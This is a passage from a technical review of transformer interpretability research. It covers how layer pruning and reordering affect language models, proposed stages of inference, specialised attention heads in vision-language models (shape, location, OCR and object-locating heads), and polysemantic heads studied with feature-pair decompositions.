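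| Model | Share of layers removed when MMLU accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 models | 45% to 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen models | 20% |

Gromov and colleagues took this as a sign that the shallower layers store most of the knowledge these tests require. However, the models' loss on ordinary web text rose steadily with the share of layers removed. Removing any layers also made Llama 2 70B worse at GSM8K's mathematics problems and at HellaSwag.

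They considered whether the deeper layers might be needed for reasoning, or for writing any long answer, because errors add up. When the pruned model wrote out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its accuracy again held steady at first, which favours the reasoning explanation. HellaSwag is weaker evidence for that explanation, because choosing a plausible ending is close to ordinary text prediction, which had also got worse.

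### Repeating and reordering layers

If a model works without some of its middle layers, the middle layers might all be doing the same thing. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) tested this mainly on Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. The researchers ran the first and last few layers as usual and rearranged the ones in between, without retraining Llama 2.

Replacing all the middle layers with copies of the centre one did by far the most damage, so the middle layers are not interchangeable. It was worse than skipping them, apparently because running one layer many times in a row pushes the stream vector away from anything the later layers received in training.

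Sun and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B did better with its middle layers in reverse order than with them skipped, and better still with them in random order. They also ran the middle layers in parallel, giving them all the same input and averaging their outputs. This did more harm than reversing them, but feeding the average back in for two more rounds made it one of the least harmful changes.

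"Transformer Layers as Painters" compares the middle layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line. Each painter can add to a canvas from any of the others, but one may paint wheels and another birds. The comparison fits Llama 2 and Mistral 7B better than Pythia-6.9B, which was less tolerant of changes in layer order.

The order of the layers mattered most for mathematics. When its middle layers ran in parallel, Llama 2 7B set up a problem about the price of clothes correctly but calculated 42 × 3 as 142. This suggests that arithmetic depends on some layers using the results of earlier ones.

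### Four stages of inference

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) made smaller changes to GPT-2 and Pythia models, deleting one layer at a time or swapping two adjacent layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. But changing the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia, but not in GPT-2.

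Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements to propose that models process text in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Combines fragments and neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early heads attend more to nearby tokens, and the model fails without the first layer |
| Feature engineering | Builds up information about the text | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
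| Prediction ensembling | Turns that information into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common from about halfway |
| Residual sharpening | Removes information that is no longer needed and adjusts confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

"Ensembling" means that many neurons contribute to the same prediction, so losing a few matters little. For example, probes could predict whether the next token would end in "-ing" better from a group of neurons than from any one neuron. The last stage, "sharpening", fits Gerstner and Schütze's finding that neurons in the last layers tend to weaken the signals they detect. But the predictions of some Pythia models become less confident in the final layers, so the name is not always accurate.

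Lad and colleagues caution that the stages overlap and that they averaged their measurements over many tokens, so an individual token may not follow the same pattern. They tested models with at most 6.9 billion parameters.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) give more direct evidence for the first stage. They used activation patching to find where Llama 2 7B joins the fragments of English words, and traced the process to layer 1. Attention carries information from the earlier fragments to the last one, sometimes through the fragments in between, and the MLP layer combines it with the last fragment's own embedding. Previous work had located this process only in the early to middle layers. A probe on early activations could also detect quite reliably whether the joining had succeeded.

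### Removing only the attention or only the MLP

Deleting a whole layer doesn't show whether its attention or its MLP mattered. Men and colleagues separated the effects of the two in the last layer of Llama 2 7B, using 100 text samples.

| Removed from the last layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention | 7.65 |
| MLP | 12.35 |
| Both | 13.37 |

Losing the MLP causes nearly all the damage. Men and colleagues suggest that the last MLP layer works with the unembedding matrix to choose the next token. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) likewise found that deeper layers of Llama 2 models change the stream less, except for the last one, which changes it most.

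Measurements by Lad and colleagues help explain why late attention matters less. In the models they studied, attention outputs were large compared with MLP outputs in the early layers and generally shrank relative to them later. MLP outputs were largest near the end. By then, attention has already moved much of the information needed for the prediction. Late heads can also be idle, whereas late MLP layers have to finish converting that information into a choice of token. The comparison is slightly uneven because the MLP has more parameters.

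The result for the last layer doesn't apply to every depth. Without attention in the earliest layers, for example, a model couldn't join the fragments of a word. Measures of damage can also conflict. Sun and colleagues cite a study of models with more than 5 billion parameters, in which removing attention and MLP layers separately gave better task accuracy but worse perplexity than removing whole layers.

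### Why deep layers change the stream so little

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) is the main source for the view that deep layers only refine a prediction. According to *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), the 2025 study found that the second half of a model's layers contributes much less to the residual stream than the first half, and concluded that the later layers don't perform fundamentally new computations.

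One explanation, known as the "curse of depth", blames normalisation. Because most current models normalise only what each layer reads, a layer's output stays about the same size however long the stream vector becomes. Meanwhile, the stream itself keeps growing. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. After $L$ layers the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$, and the cosine similarity between the next layer's input and output is

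$$\sqrt{\frac{L}{L+1}}.$$

This is 0.87 after 3 layers and 0.994 after 80, so the importance score falls from 0.13 to 0.006. Men and colleagues derive a similar result for models with random weights and observe the same tendency in trained ones.

Experiments with very deep models support part of this account. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models of different depths and found that the layers of deeper models were less useful and more redundant. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with this kind of normalisation stopped improving beyond 256 layers and got worse at 512. The pattern also appears in a protein model with 15 billion parameters, where *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that skipping many of the layers in the second half has little effect on the layers that follow.

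The usefulness of later layers seems to depend on how a model learns as well as on how it normalises the stream. One method slows the stream's growth by multiplying the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this scaling didn't improve the use of depth in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Starting with a shallow model and adding layers during training did improve it, with or without the scaling.

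A small change to the stream can still be important, as the example with two candidate tokens shows. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) also distinguishes how much a layer contributes from whether it computes anything useful. It cites evidence that the last layers can make an answer worse by shifting the prediction towards generic words, so stopping at an earlier layer sometimes gives better results.

### Which layers does reasoning need?

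The strongest evidence against the refinement view comes from tests on mathematics problems. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) removed one layer at a time from Qwen and Llama models. Performance fell most consistently when layer 23 was removed from the Qwen models, and mostly when layer 15 or 18 was removed from the Llama models. The same layers mattered before and after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. By contrast, removing the first two layers in Llama, or layer 1 in Qwen, left the models unable to write coherent text at all.

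Men and colleagues suggested that pruned models do badly at writing tasks because small errors accumulate. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested arithmetic without requiring the model to write out a solution, and removing single layers near the middle still reduced accuracy substantially. Accumulated errors therefore can't be the full explanation. Removing single layers harmed summaries much less, except where it damaged the model's writing in general.

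Removing layers also reduces the benefit of longer reasoning. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) gave two reasoning models between 512 and 8,192 tokens to think before answering. Extra tokens normally help, but this gain collapsed when two or three layers were removed. In one 7-billion-parameter model, removing a single layer substantially reduced the gain.

These results show that some layers are hard to replace, but many of those layers are not especially deep. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* found that removing early or middle layers lowered accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics questions, and that mathematics was sensitive to removals across more of the network than HellaSwag was. So reasoning, at least in mathematics, depends on earlier layers as well as deep ones.

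A layer that only refines the result could still be essential to mathematics, because one wrong digit makes an arithmetic answer wrong, while a summary can still be good with slightly worse wording. A large drop in accuracy after removing a layer therefore doesn't prove that the layer computed something new.

If later layers do work that only hard problems need, a model should settle on an answer earlier when the problem is easy. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* tested this on a relational reasoning task with GPT-2 and Pythia models, and the result depended on how the models were fine-tuned. Models fine-tuned without constraints reached plausible answers earlier on easier problems and used more layers overall to combine information. Models fine-tuned under constraints that preserved their general language ability didn't reach plausible answers any earlier on easier problems.

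## Do components specialise in models that also process images?

A transformer can process an image much as it processes text, so researchers have used the same methods to look for specialised parts in image models. They have found heads that respond to colours, locate objects and read printed words. But many tests show only what a head attends to or writes, not whether the model's output depends on that head.

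### How an image becomes tokens

The usual image encoder, a vision transformer, cuts an image into square patches. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. A matrix maps each patch's pixels to a vector, and the encoder adds a signal for the patch's position. The vectors then pass through attention heads and MLP layers, as token embeddings do in a language model. Attention is normally unmasked, so any patch can attend to any other, as tokens can in BERT.

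Models join images and text in three main ways:

- CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has separate encoders for images and text. Each encoder produces one vector per input, and training makes the vectors of matching images and captions similar. No head reads both.
- Cross-attention models, such as DeepMind's Flamingo, add extra layers to a language model. The queries in these layers come from the text, and the keys and values come from the image.
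- Most current vision-language models use a small adapter to convert the encoder's output into vectors as wide as the language model's residual stream. They put these vectors in the same sequence as the text tokens, so the language model's ordinary heads can attend to patches as well as words.

The studies below cover image encoders and models with adapters. Their results may not apply to cross-attention models, where the architecture determines which heads can attend to the image.

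### Heads for shapes, colours and places

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split CLIP's image vector into contributions from its components, much as others had split the logits of language models. The encoder adds a "class token" to the patches and uses only that token's final vector. Setting normalisation aside, the vector for image $I$ is

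$$M(I) = P x_0 + \sum_l P a_l + \sum_l P m_l,$$

where $x_0$ is the class token's starting vector, $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the attention and MLP outputs at its position, and $P$ maps them to the space that images and text share.

CLIP classifies an image by choosing the description, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", whose vector is most similar to the image's. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of every MLP layer in one version, ViT-L, with their averages. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Doing the same to all attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but doing it to those four lowered accuracy drastically.

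This is nearly the reverse of Llama 2 7B, where removing the last MLP layer did far more damage than removing the last attention layer. But the CLIP experiment changed only direct contributions. The late heads still received everything the MLP layers had written to the residual stream, so the MLP layers may have a large indirect effect.

Each head's contribution is a vector in the shared space, so sentences can describe it. Gandelsman and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate 3,498 descriptions of images. For each head, their algorithm finds the sentence whose match with the head's output varies most from image to image, because an output that is the same for every image doesn't help to tell images apart. The algorithm then removes that sentence's direction from the outputs and from the other sentences, and repeats.

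| Head in ViT-L | Label | Two of its top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colours | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| Layer 22, head 2 | Locations | "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people" |

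To test the descriptions, Gandelsman and colleagues kept only the part of each late head's output that 60 sentences could express, and replaced all other contributions with averages. Accuracy was still 72.8%, so the sentences capture most of the information. A head may still have more than one role, because its 60 sentences can cover many subjects. The researchers acknowledge that not every head captured a single property. Some heads may have a clear role only in combination with others.

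They also used the labels to reduce a known error. CLIP often misclassifies waterbirds photographed on land, because it relies on the background. Ablating the direct contributions of the heads they had labelled as location heads raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of photographs from 47.7% to 72.9%. When they ablated five random sets of 10 heads instead, the best set reached 57.7%. In the largest CLIP model, ablating the location heads raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%, but ablating random heads gave no gain.

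### Object and background heads

How far each patch can attend also affects how heads specialise. The computation needed for full attention grows with the square of the number of patches, so some encoders split the image into separate windows in most layers. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two 32-layer encoders trained from scratch, one with full attention throughout and the other with windows in 28 layers.

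They added up the attention that each patch received from all the others,

$$r_h(j) = \sum_i A_{ij}^{(h)},$$

and calculated the probability $p_h$ that a random object patch receives more attention than a random background patch. The head's score is the larger of $p_h$ and $1 - p_h$. A head that favours objects 80% of the time and a head that favours the background 80% of the time both score 0.8, while a head with no preference scores 0.5.

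The table shows the average score over all heads for several designs. All but the full-attention ones change only the 28 local layers.

| Attention | Average score |
|---|---|
| Separate windows | 0.577 |
| Overlapping windows, patches in their original order | 0.588 |
| Overlapping windows, patches in order row by row | 0.600 |
| The same, with a learned constant in the softmax | 0.598 |
| Full attention | 0.606 |
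| Full attention with the constant | 0.611 |

Some heads clearly separate objects from background, but an average of 0.606 means a typical head's preference is weak. The difference between designs is more consistent. Among 16 openly available encoders and vision-language models, the 11 with full attention averaged about 0.631 and the five with separate windows averaged 0.585. The two ranges didn't overlap.

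He and colleagues used these results to design a hybrid called Ariadne Attention. It repeats a block of eight layers. Four use overlapping windows along the rows of the image, three use them along the columns, and one uses full attention. The windowed layers also have the learned constant, which lets heads attend less to irrelevant patches. On 20 image tasks, the hybrid averaged 40.40, compared with 40.92 for full attention and 37.35 for separate windows.

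Attention took 6.5 times less computation than in the full-attention encoder, but the whole encoder ran only 13.5% faster on images 896 pixels wide because attention is just one part of its computation. Compared with separate windows, the hybrid scored 11.0 points higher at finding details in high-resolution photographs and 9.8 points higher on questions about documents, but slightly lower at counting and on charts.

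The specialisation score correlated strongly with average performance across eight designs (0.858). But designs that let information travel further across an image could raise both specialisation and performance without one causing the other. He and colleagues also used only one random seed and a language model with just half a billion parameters. The hybrid's results are good evidence that wider attention helps, but they give weaker support to the idea that specialised heads are the reason.

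### Head Pursuit

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, looked for heads that write about a chosen concept, in language models and in the language-model part of vision-language models. Their method is based on matching pursuit, an older technique for approximating a signal with a few vectors from a fixed list. The list here consists of the tokens' unembedding vectors. For each head, the method works as follows:

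1. Record the head's output on many inputs. For an image, average the outputs over the patches.
2. Find the token whose vector matches the outputs best across all inputs. If $D_j$ is the vector of token $j$ and $R_i$ is what remains to be explained for input $i$, choose the token with the largest $\sum_i |D_j \cdot R_i|$. At the start, $R_i$ is the whole output.
3. Find the combination of all tokens chosen so far that comes closest to the original outputs.
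4. Subtract this approximation from the outputs to get the new $R_i$, and return to step 2.

Suppose a head's outputs on two images are (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), and the vectors for "red", "crimson" and "two" are (1, 0, 0), (0.9, 0, 0.44) and (0, 1, 0). The totals in step 2 are 6, 5.4 and 2, so the method picks "red". Subtracting the "red" component from the outputs leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). The total for "crimson" is now 0, so the method picks "two" next. The logit lens would have ranked "crimson" second for both images, although it explains nothing in the outputs beyond what "red" explains.

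Basile and colleagues rank heads for a concept by limiting the list to related words and measuring how much of the variation in each head's outputs those words can explain. In the example, the outputs have a total squared length of 20. Colour words account for 18, or 90%, and "two" accounts for the other 10%, so the head would rank much higher for colours than for numbers.

In the language model Mistral-7B, one head's top tokens were all months and another's were mostly nationalities. Reversing the sign of the outputs of eight heads selected for country names hurt performance on quiz questions about countries more than on other questions, while reversing random heads had no significant effect. Reversing a head changes the output by twice as much as removing it, so these results can't be compared directly with those from pruning.

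The next table shows the effect on image classification in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a vision-language model built on Mistral-7B. The figures are percentages of the unedited model's accuracy. The random columns give the median of 10 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Images | 8 selected | 8 random | 32 selected | 32 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 69 | 100 | 12 | 99 |
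| House numbers | 78 | 101 | 17 | 102 |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 95 | 3 | 88 |
| Satellite images | 79 | 92 | 42 | 74 |
| Aerial scenes | 91 | 100 | 46 | 93 |
| Textures | 101 | 99 | 58 | 96 |

Basile and colleagues report that editing about 1% of heads can reliably control a concept. In this experiment, reversing eight heads (0.8% of the total) severely reduced accuracy only for traffic signs. Reversing 16 heads cut accuracy to 28% of its original level for handwritten digits, 25% for house numbers and 64% for satellite images. Large losses for aerial scenes and textures required reversing 32 heads, or about 3%. Reversing the heads selected for digits also impaired recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numbers.

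The experiment can't fully separate recognising what an image shows from naming it. The researchers selected heads using the class names and counted an answer only if it matched a class name exactly, so a model with those heads reversed might still recognise a texture but fail to write the required word.

The effects were more precise in captions. The researchers reversed the outputs of 16 heads to suppress a concept, or multiplied them by 5 to enhance it, and counted related words in captions of everyday photographs. The counts are scaled so that 100 is the number of related words without any edit.

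| Words about | Suppressed, selected heads | Suppressed, random heads | Enhanced, selected heads | Enhanced, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 18 | 115 | 139 | 102 |
| Sentiments | 10 | 132 | 497 | 88 |
| Quantities | 10 | 103 | 150 | 96 |

The captions kept at least 83% of their original score for similarity to human-written captions. Suppressing colours, for example, changed "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" to "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". Editing only eight heads still worked well for colours and sentiments but had little effect on quantities.

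These heads influence which words the model writes, and the random controls rule out general damage as the explanation. But the test counts words, so it doesn't show whether an added colour or number is correct. The heads may have promoted the same words in Mistral-7B before anyone connected it to an image encoder.

### Heads that locate objects

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, looked for heads that attend to the object a phrase describes. They measured attention from the last text token to the image and kept heads that gave the image a large share. Among these, they looked for heads whose attention was concentrated in one place. They marked the patches that received above-average attention, grouped neighbouring ones into regions, and calculated

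$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is region $i$'s share of the marked patches. A single region gives 0, and two regions of equal size give 0.69. The researchers repeated this for 1,000 pairs of images and phrases and counted how often each head was among the 10 with the lowest values.

The top three heads were enough to locate objects well. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, a box drawn around the area they attended to matched the right object in 87.2% of cases on one standard test. Shikra-13B, a model of similar size trained on the task, scored 87.8%, and the best earlier method without such training scored 65.0%. Choosing the three heads with the most concentrated attention separately for each image gave only 67.4%, because a head can attend to one compact area that has nothing to do with the phrase.

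The selection found heads that track objects' locations, which is striking because it didn't use the true locations. Kang and colleagues found such heads in ten models. The evidence is mostly about where the heads attend. It shows that their attention contains the object's location, but not that the model uses these heads to answer questions about the object.

### Heads that read text in images

Retrieval heads, which copy from long texts in language models, have close counterparts in vision-language models that work on printed words in images. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, adapted the needle-in-a-haystack test to use a series of images. They scored each head by how often it attended most to the patches showing the text the model was writing, and called the high-scoring heads OCR (optical character recognition) heads.

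They then masked 20 OCR heads, 20 text retrieval heads or 20 random heads in Qwen2-VL-7B. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

| Questions about | No masking | OCR heads | Retrieval heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A document image | 76.3 | 59.7 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| Several document images | 69.1 | 47.7 | 62.4 | 67.7 |
| Text passages (Natural Questions) | 58.0 | 56.8 | 36.4 | 57.3 |
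| Text passages (HotpotQA) | 49.6 | 47.5 | 37.3 | 48.9 |

OCR heads mattered more for images and retrieval heads more for text. The separation was even clearer in InternVL2-8B on single documents, where masking OCR heads lowered the score from 39.1 to 24.2 and masking retrieval heads lowered it only to 38.2. In Qwen2-VL-7B, however, masking just 10 OCR heads did no more damage on single documents than masking 10 random heads.

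Baek and colleagues concluded that OCR heads and retrieval heads are distinct. Part of their evidence is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one, which was 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL2-8B. The first figure isn't especially low, since two groups of 20 heads that share half their members would score 10/30, or 0.33. Unequal group sizes also limit the score. They found nearly twice as many OCR heads as retrieval heads on average, and if 38 OCR heads included all 20 retrieval heads, the score would be only 0.53.

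Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, found much more overlap when models transcribed whole texts, tables and formulas. In Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B, 13 to 17 of the top 20 heads for transcription were also among the top 20 for text retrieval. Ablating the top 20 retrieval heads in Qwen2-VL-2B raised the error rate on printed text from 0.11 to 0.62, and ablating the heads for transcribing text, tables or formulas cut recall on the text retrieval test from 0.91 to between 0.25 and 0.40. In Qwen3-VL-2B, ablating the top 20 transcription heads didn't affect retrieval, but ablating 27 often did.

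Huangfu and colleagues used patching to test what the shared heads carry, with pairs of images that differed in one character. They kept the attention weights from the first image but replaced the heads' value vectors at that character's image patches with those from the second. This raised the second character's logit by 4.48 relative to the first's, compared with 0.66 for random heads. Replacing the same number of value vectors elsewhere in the image had almost no effect. The heads therefore pass on which character is at the position they attend to, although the swap never changed the model's answer.

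The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. Transcribing a page is more like copying from a text than answering a question about an image is. Huangfu and colleagues also trained the general models further on transcription, and 17 to 20 of the top 20 heads stayed the same. The training apparently strengthened or weakened existing copying heads instead of creating new ones.

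*SparseMM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar reading test and found that fewer than 5% of heads scored highly. It called these "visual heads". Masking them lowered scores on two tests of reading text in images much more than masking random heads did. The results varied more when the researchers used photographs of objects to find the heads, so "visual" may be too broad a label for heads selected with a reading test.

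These heads are useful for saving memory, as retrieval heads are in language models. Image tokens made up 90% to 99% of the input in five of the tests, so storing their keys and values takes a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues gave more storage to heads with higher scores. With an average of 64 stored tokens per head, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 0.743 on a test of reading text in images, compared with 0.489 when they assigned the scores at random. With 2,048 tokens per head, it scored 0.821.

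Vision-language models also have a small share of components that specialise. The evidence is strongest for reading, where ablating the specialised heads has larger effects than ablating random ones, and patching shows what information they move.

### Attention sinks in images

In language models, attention heads often attend to the first token when no other token is relevant. *See What You Are Told* (2025) extended this idea to "visual attention sinks", which are image patches that receive a lot of attention but contribute little useful information. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) covers methods that redirect attention from these patches to more relevant parts of the image, so that models don't describe things that aren't there.

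*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found visual sinks in seven of the ten models it tested. In these seven, the sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image, compared with at most 12% in the other three.

The same study traces visual sinks to the language model rather than the image. Gemma 4 is an exception that may help explain why they form. In most of its layers, a token can attend only to nearby tokens, so the question's tokens can't reach the usual sink in the text, and image patches serve as sinks instead. In the layers with full attention, where the text sink is within reach, no patch receives a large share of the attention. This fits the usual explanation of sinks in language models. The survey also describes sinks inside image encoders, mostly in early layers, and those can't come from the language model.

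Redirecting attention may bring only small gains. In the four strongest OCR heads, Baek and colleagues moved part of the attention on the first token to other tokens, and scores on document questions rose by 0.3 to 0.9 points.

### Do images and text use the same circuit?

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the circuits that Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B use for image and text versions of five tasks. The tasks were counting (for example, bananas in a picture or in a list of words), arithmetic, the order of objects in a scene, facts about people and landmarks, and sentiment. The researchers scored heads and MLP neurons with attribution patching and took the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

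On average, the image and text circuits shared only about 18% of their components. The overlap was almost zero at the image or the text that replaced it, 12% at the question, and 38% at the last token, where the model produces its answer. These figures are adjusted for the overlap expected by chance.

Different components can still do the same job. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by swapping components between the circuits for the image and text tasks. Performance hardly changed when they swapped the components that process the question or those at the last token. It fell to the level of random components when they swapped those that process the image or its text equivalent. The model thus seems to process the two kinds of input differently and then treat the question and answer in much the same way.

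The high overlap that Huangfu and colleagues found between reading and retrieval heads is more consistent with this result than it first appears. They scored heads while the model was producing its output, the stage at which Nikankin and colleagues found the most overlap. They also left out MLP neurons and studied only copying.

Models usually did better on the text version of a task. In the middle layers, the vectors at image patches were quite unlike those for the equivalent words. They became more similar only in later layers, after information from the patches had already passed to later positions. Nikankin and colleagues therefore recorded the patch vectors in later layers, ran the model again and inserted them into earlier layers. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about a third of the gap with text. They tried many pairs of layers and used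 the best one for each case, which may make the gain look larger than it would be in practice.

### Removable heads, stored facts and layer stages

The random controls in "Head Pursuit" give some evidence that vision-language models, like language models, can work without many of their heads. Reversing 32 random heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B left it with at least 88% of its original accuracy on five of the six image tasks. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which have fewer heads, reversing the same number cut accuracy on traffic signs to 41% and 38% of the original, but accuracy on handwritten digits stayed above 90%. The number of heads that seem dispensable depends heavily on the test, as it does in language models.

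Heads with low visual scores can also be useful. When Wang and colleagues gave them almost no storage beyond the most recent 32 tokens, one LLaVA model's reading score fell from 0.519 to 0.145, while two other models' scores barely changed.

None of these studies tests whether MLP layers store the facts that a model recalls about an image. Nikankin and colleagues included MLP neurons in their circuits for people and landmarks, but they didn't trace where the facts were stored. CLIP's MLP layers have only a small direct effect on its output, but they could still store facts that reach the output through later heads.

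Speech models offer a partial parallel. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) identified neurons in MLP layers that respond to properties such as speech sounds, pitch and the speaker's gender. Removing the neurons for one property severely damaged the model's performance on it. This is evidence that MLP layers specialise, but recognising pitch is a different task from recalling a fact.

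The evidence on layer stages is also indirect. CLIP's last four attention layers make most of the direct contributions to its output, and image patches in vision-language models resemble words only in later layers. These results show an order of processing, but they don't match the four stages that Lad and colleagues proposed for text. Image patches may need several more layers to reach a form that words have early on, which would explain why moving their later vectors back to earlier layers helps.

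## Is a single head the right unit to explain?

Most studies look for a head's function on one kind of text, such as sentences with two names or documents with a hidden fact. The same head may do something unrelated on other text. A function may also be divided among several heads, so that no single head shows it clearly. In either case, explaining attention one head at a time would be misleading, even though engineers build attention layers out of heads.

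### Four heads in one model

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present a tool for studying a head on a broad sample of text. It shows where the head attends, and it also splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. If the stream vector at position $i$ is roughly a sum of features $f_a$, and the one at position $j$ a sum of features $g_b$, then the score before scaling is

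$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K x_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, g_b.$$

The largest terms show which combination of features makes the head attend from $i$ to $j$. The researchers used the tool on Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, and described four of its heads.

The first is a looser kind of induction head. In a rhyming poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. The largest term pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in ordinary induction, so only the matching differs. Other heads of this type match words across languages, or the first items of two lists.

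The second head is in an early layer. Previous work had found that it helps the model keep track of the length of a line of text by attending from one line break to the one before. On other text it does two unrelated things. When the tokenizer splits a number such as "1776" into "1" and "776", the head attends from the second part to the first. It does the same with long words, such as "interpretability" when it is split into "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, and few of its examples fell outside these behaviours, so it is very probably polysemantic. This description is still incomplete, because when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had shown.

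The third head attends to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. None of the ordinary text examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question, but its other behaviours seem related. In a sentiment task or a dialogue, it attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat.

Different features are active in each case. In the residual stream, the feature for "correct answer" is nearly perpendicular to other features for relevant content, but after multiplication by the head's key weights, $W_K$, they point in similar directions. When the researchers ran the same analysis on the line-length head, the features closest to a feature for years were all about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general function. However, they examined only a handful of examples, and "attends to relevant content" is so broad that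 it could describe many heads that copy.

The fourth head attends to the item that doesn't belong. From "Madrid", it attends to Messi rather than Modrić, even though Modrić played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city.

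The head's weights help explain why it gives low attention scores to cities that match the country. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are slightly similar (an average cosine similarity of 0.17, after subtracting the averages). After the head turns the country's vector into a query and the cities' vectors into keys, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and close to zero for cities in other countries.

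On ordinary text the pattern is much less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, 87% of the head's attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") went to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features for Zambia at that position, which can't be seen from the tokens alone. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention to 8%, while replacing it with other African countries gave a median of 27%. These results fit the rule, but other examples contained no odd one out, and some weren't about places at all, so the rule covers only part of what the head does.

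### Why a polysemantic head differs from a polysemantic neuron

Whatever activates a neuron, it adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the residual stream. In superposition, one neuron might respond to both split years and line breaks, and later components would then need other neurons to tell the two apart.

A head can write in many directions because $W_O W_V$ can have as many independent output directions as the value vector has entries. For example, it could add (1, 0) after a split year and (0, 1) after a line break. A later neuron that reads only the first number would respond to split years and ignore line breaks, without help from any other head. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic with or without superposition, and they haven't determined which is true of the line-length head.

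If no superposition is involved, researchers could try to replace the head with three smaller ones, each with a single behaviour, and check that their outputs add up to the original head's output. Luger and colleagues suggest this test but haven't carried it out. If each behaviour also depends on other heads, splitting one head wouldn't be enough.

### Functions spread over several heads

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention* (2025), looked for signs of attention superposition, in which a function is spread over several heads. They trained multi-token transcoders, which, unlike the transcoders that replace MLP layers, also move information between positions:

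1. At each position $j$, it computes how active each learned feature $f$ is, $z_f(j)$.
2. It combines the attention patterns of the model's own heads, using fixed weights $c_{f,h}$ that it has learned for that feature.
3. It uses the combined pattern to carry the feature to position $i$, where it adds a multiple of an output vector $d_f$.

Leaving out constant terms, the approximation to the attention layer's output is

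$$\hat{a}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_j \Bigl(\sum_h c_{f,h} A^{(h)}_{ij}\Bigr) z_f(j).$$

For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 2 at position $j$, and two heads attend from $i$ to $j$ with attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the feature weights each head by 0.5, the combined attention is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$, and the transcoder adds $2 \times 0.5 \times d_f = d_f$.

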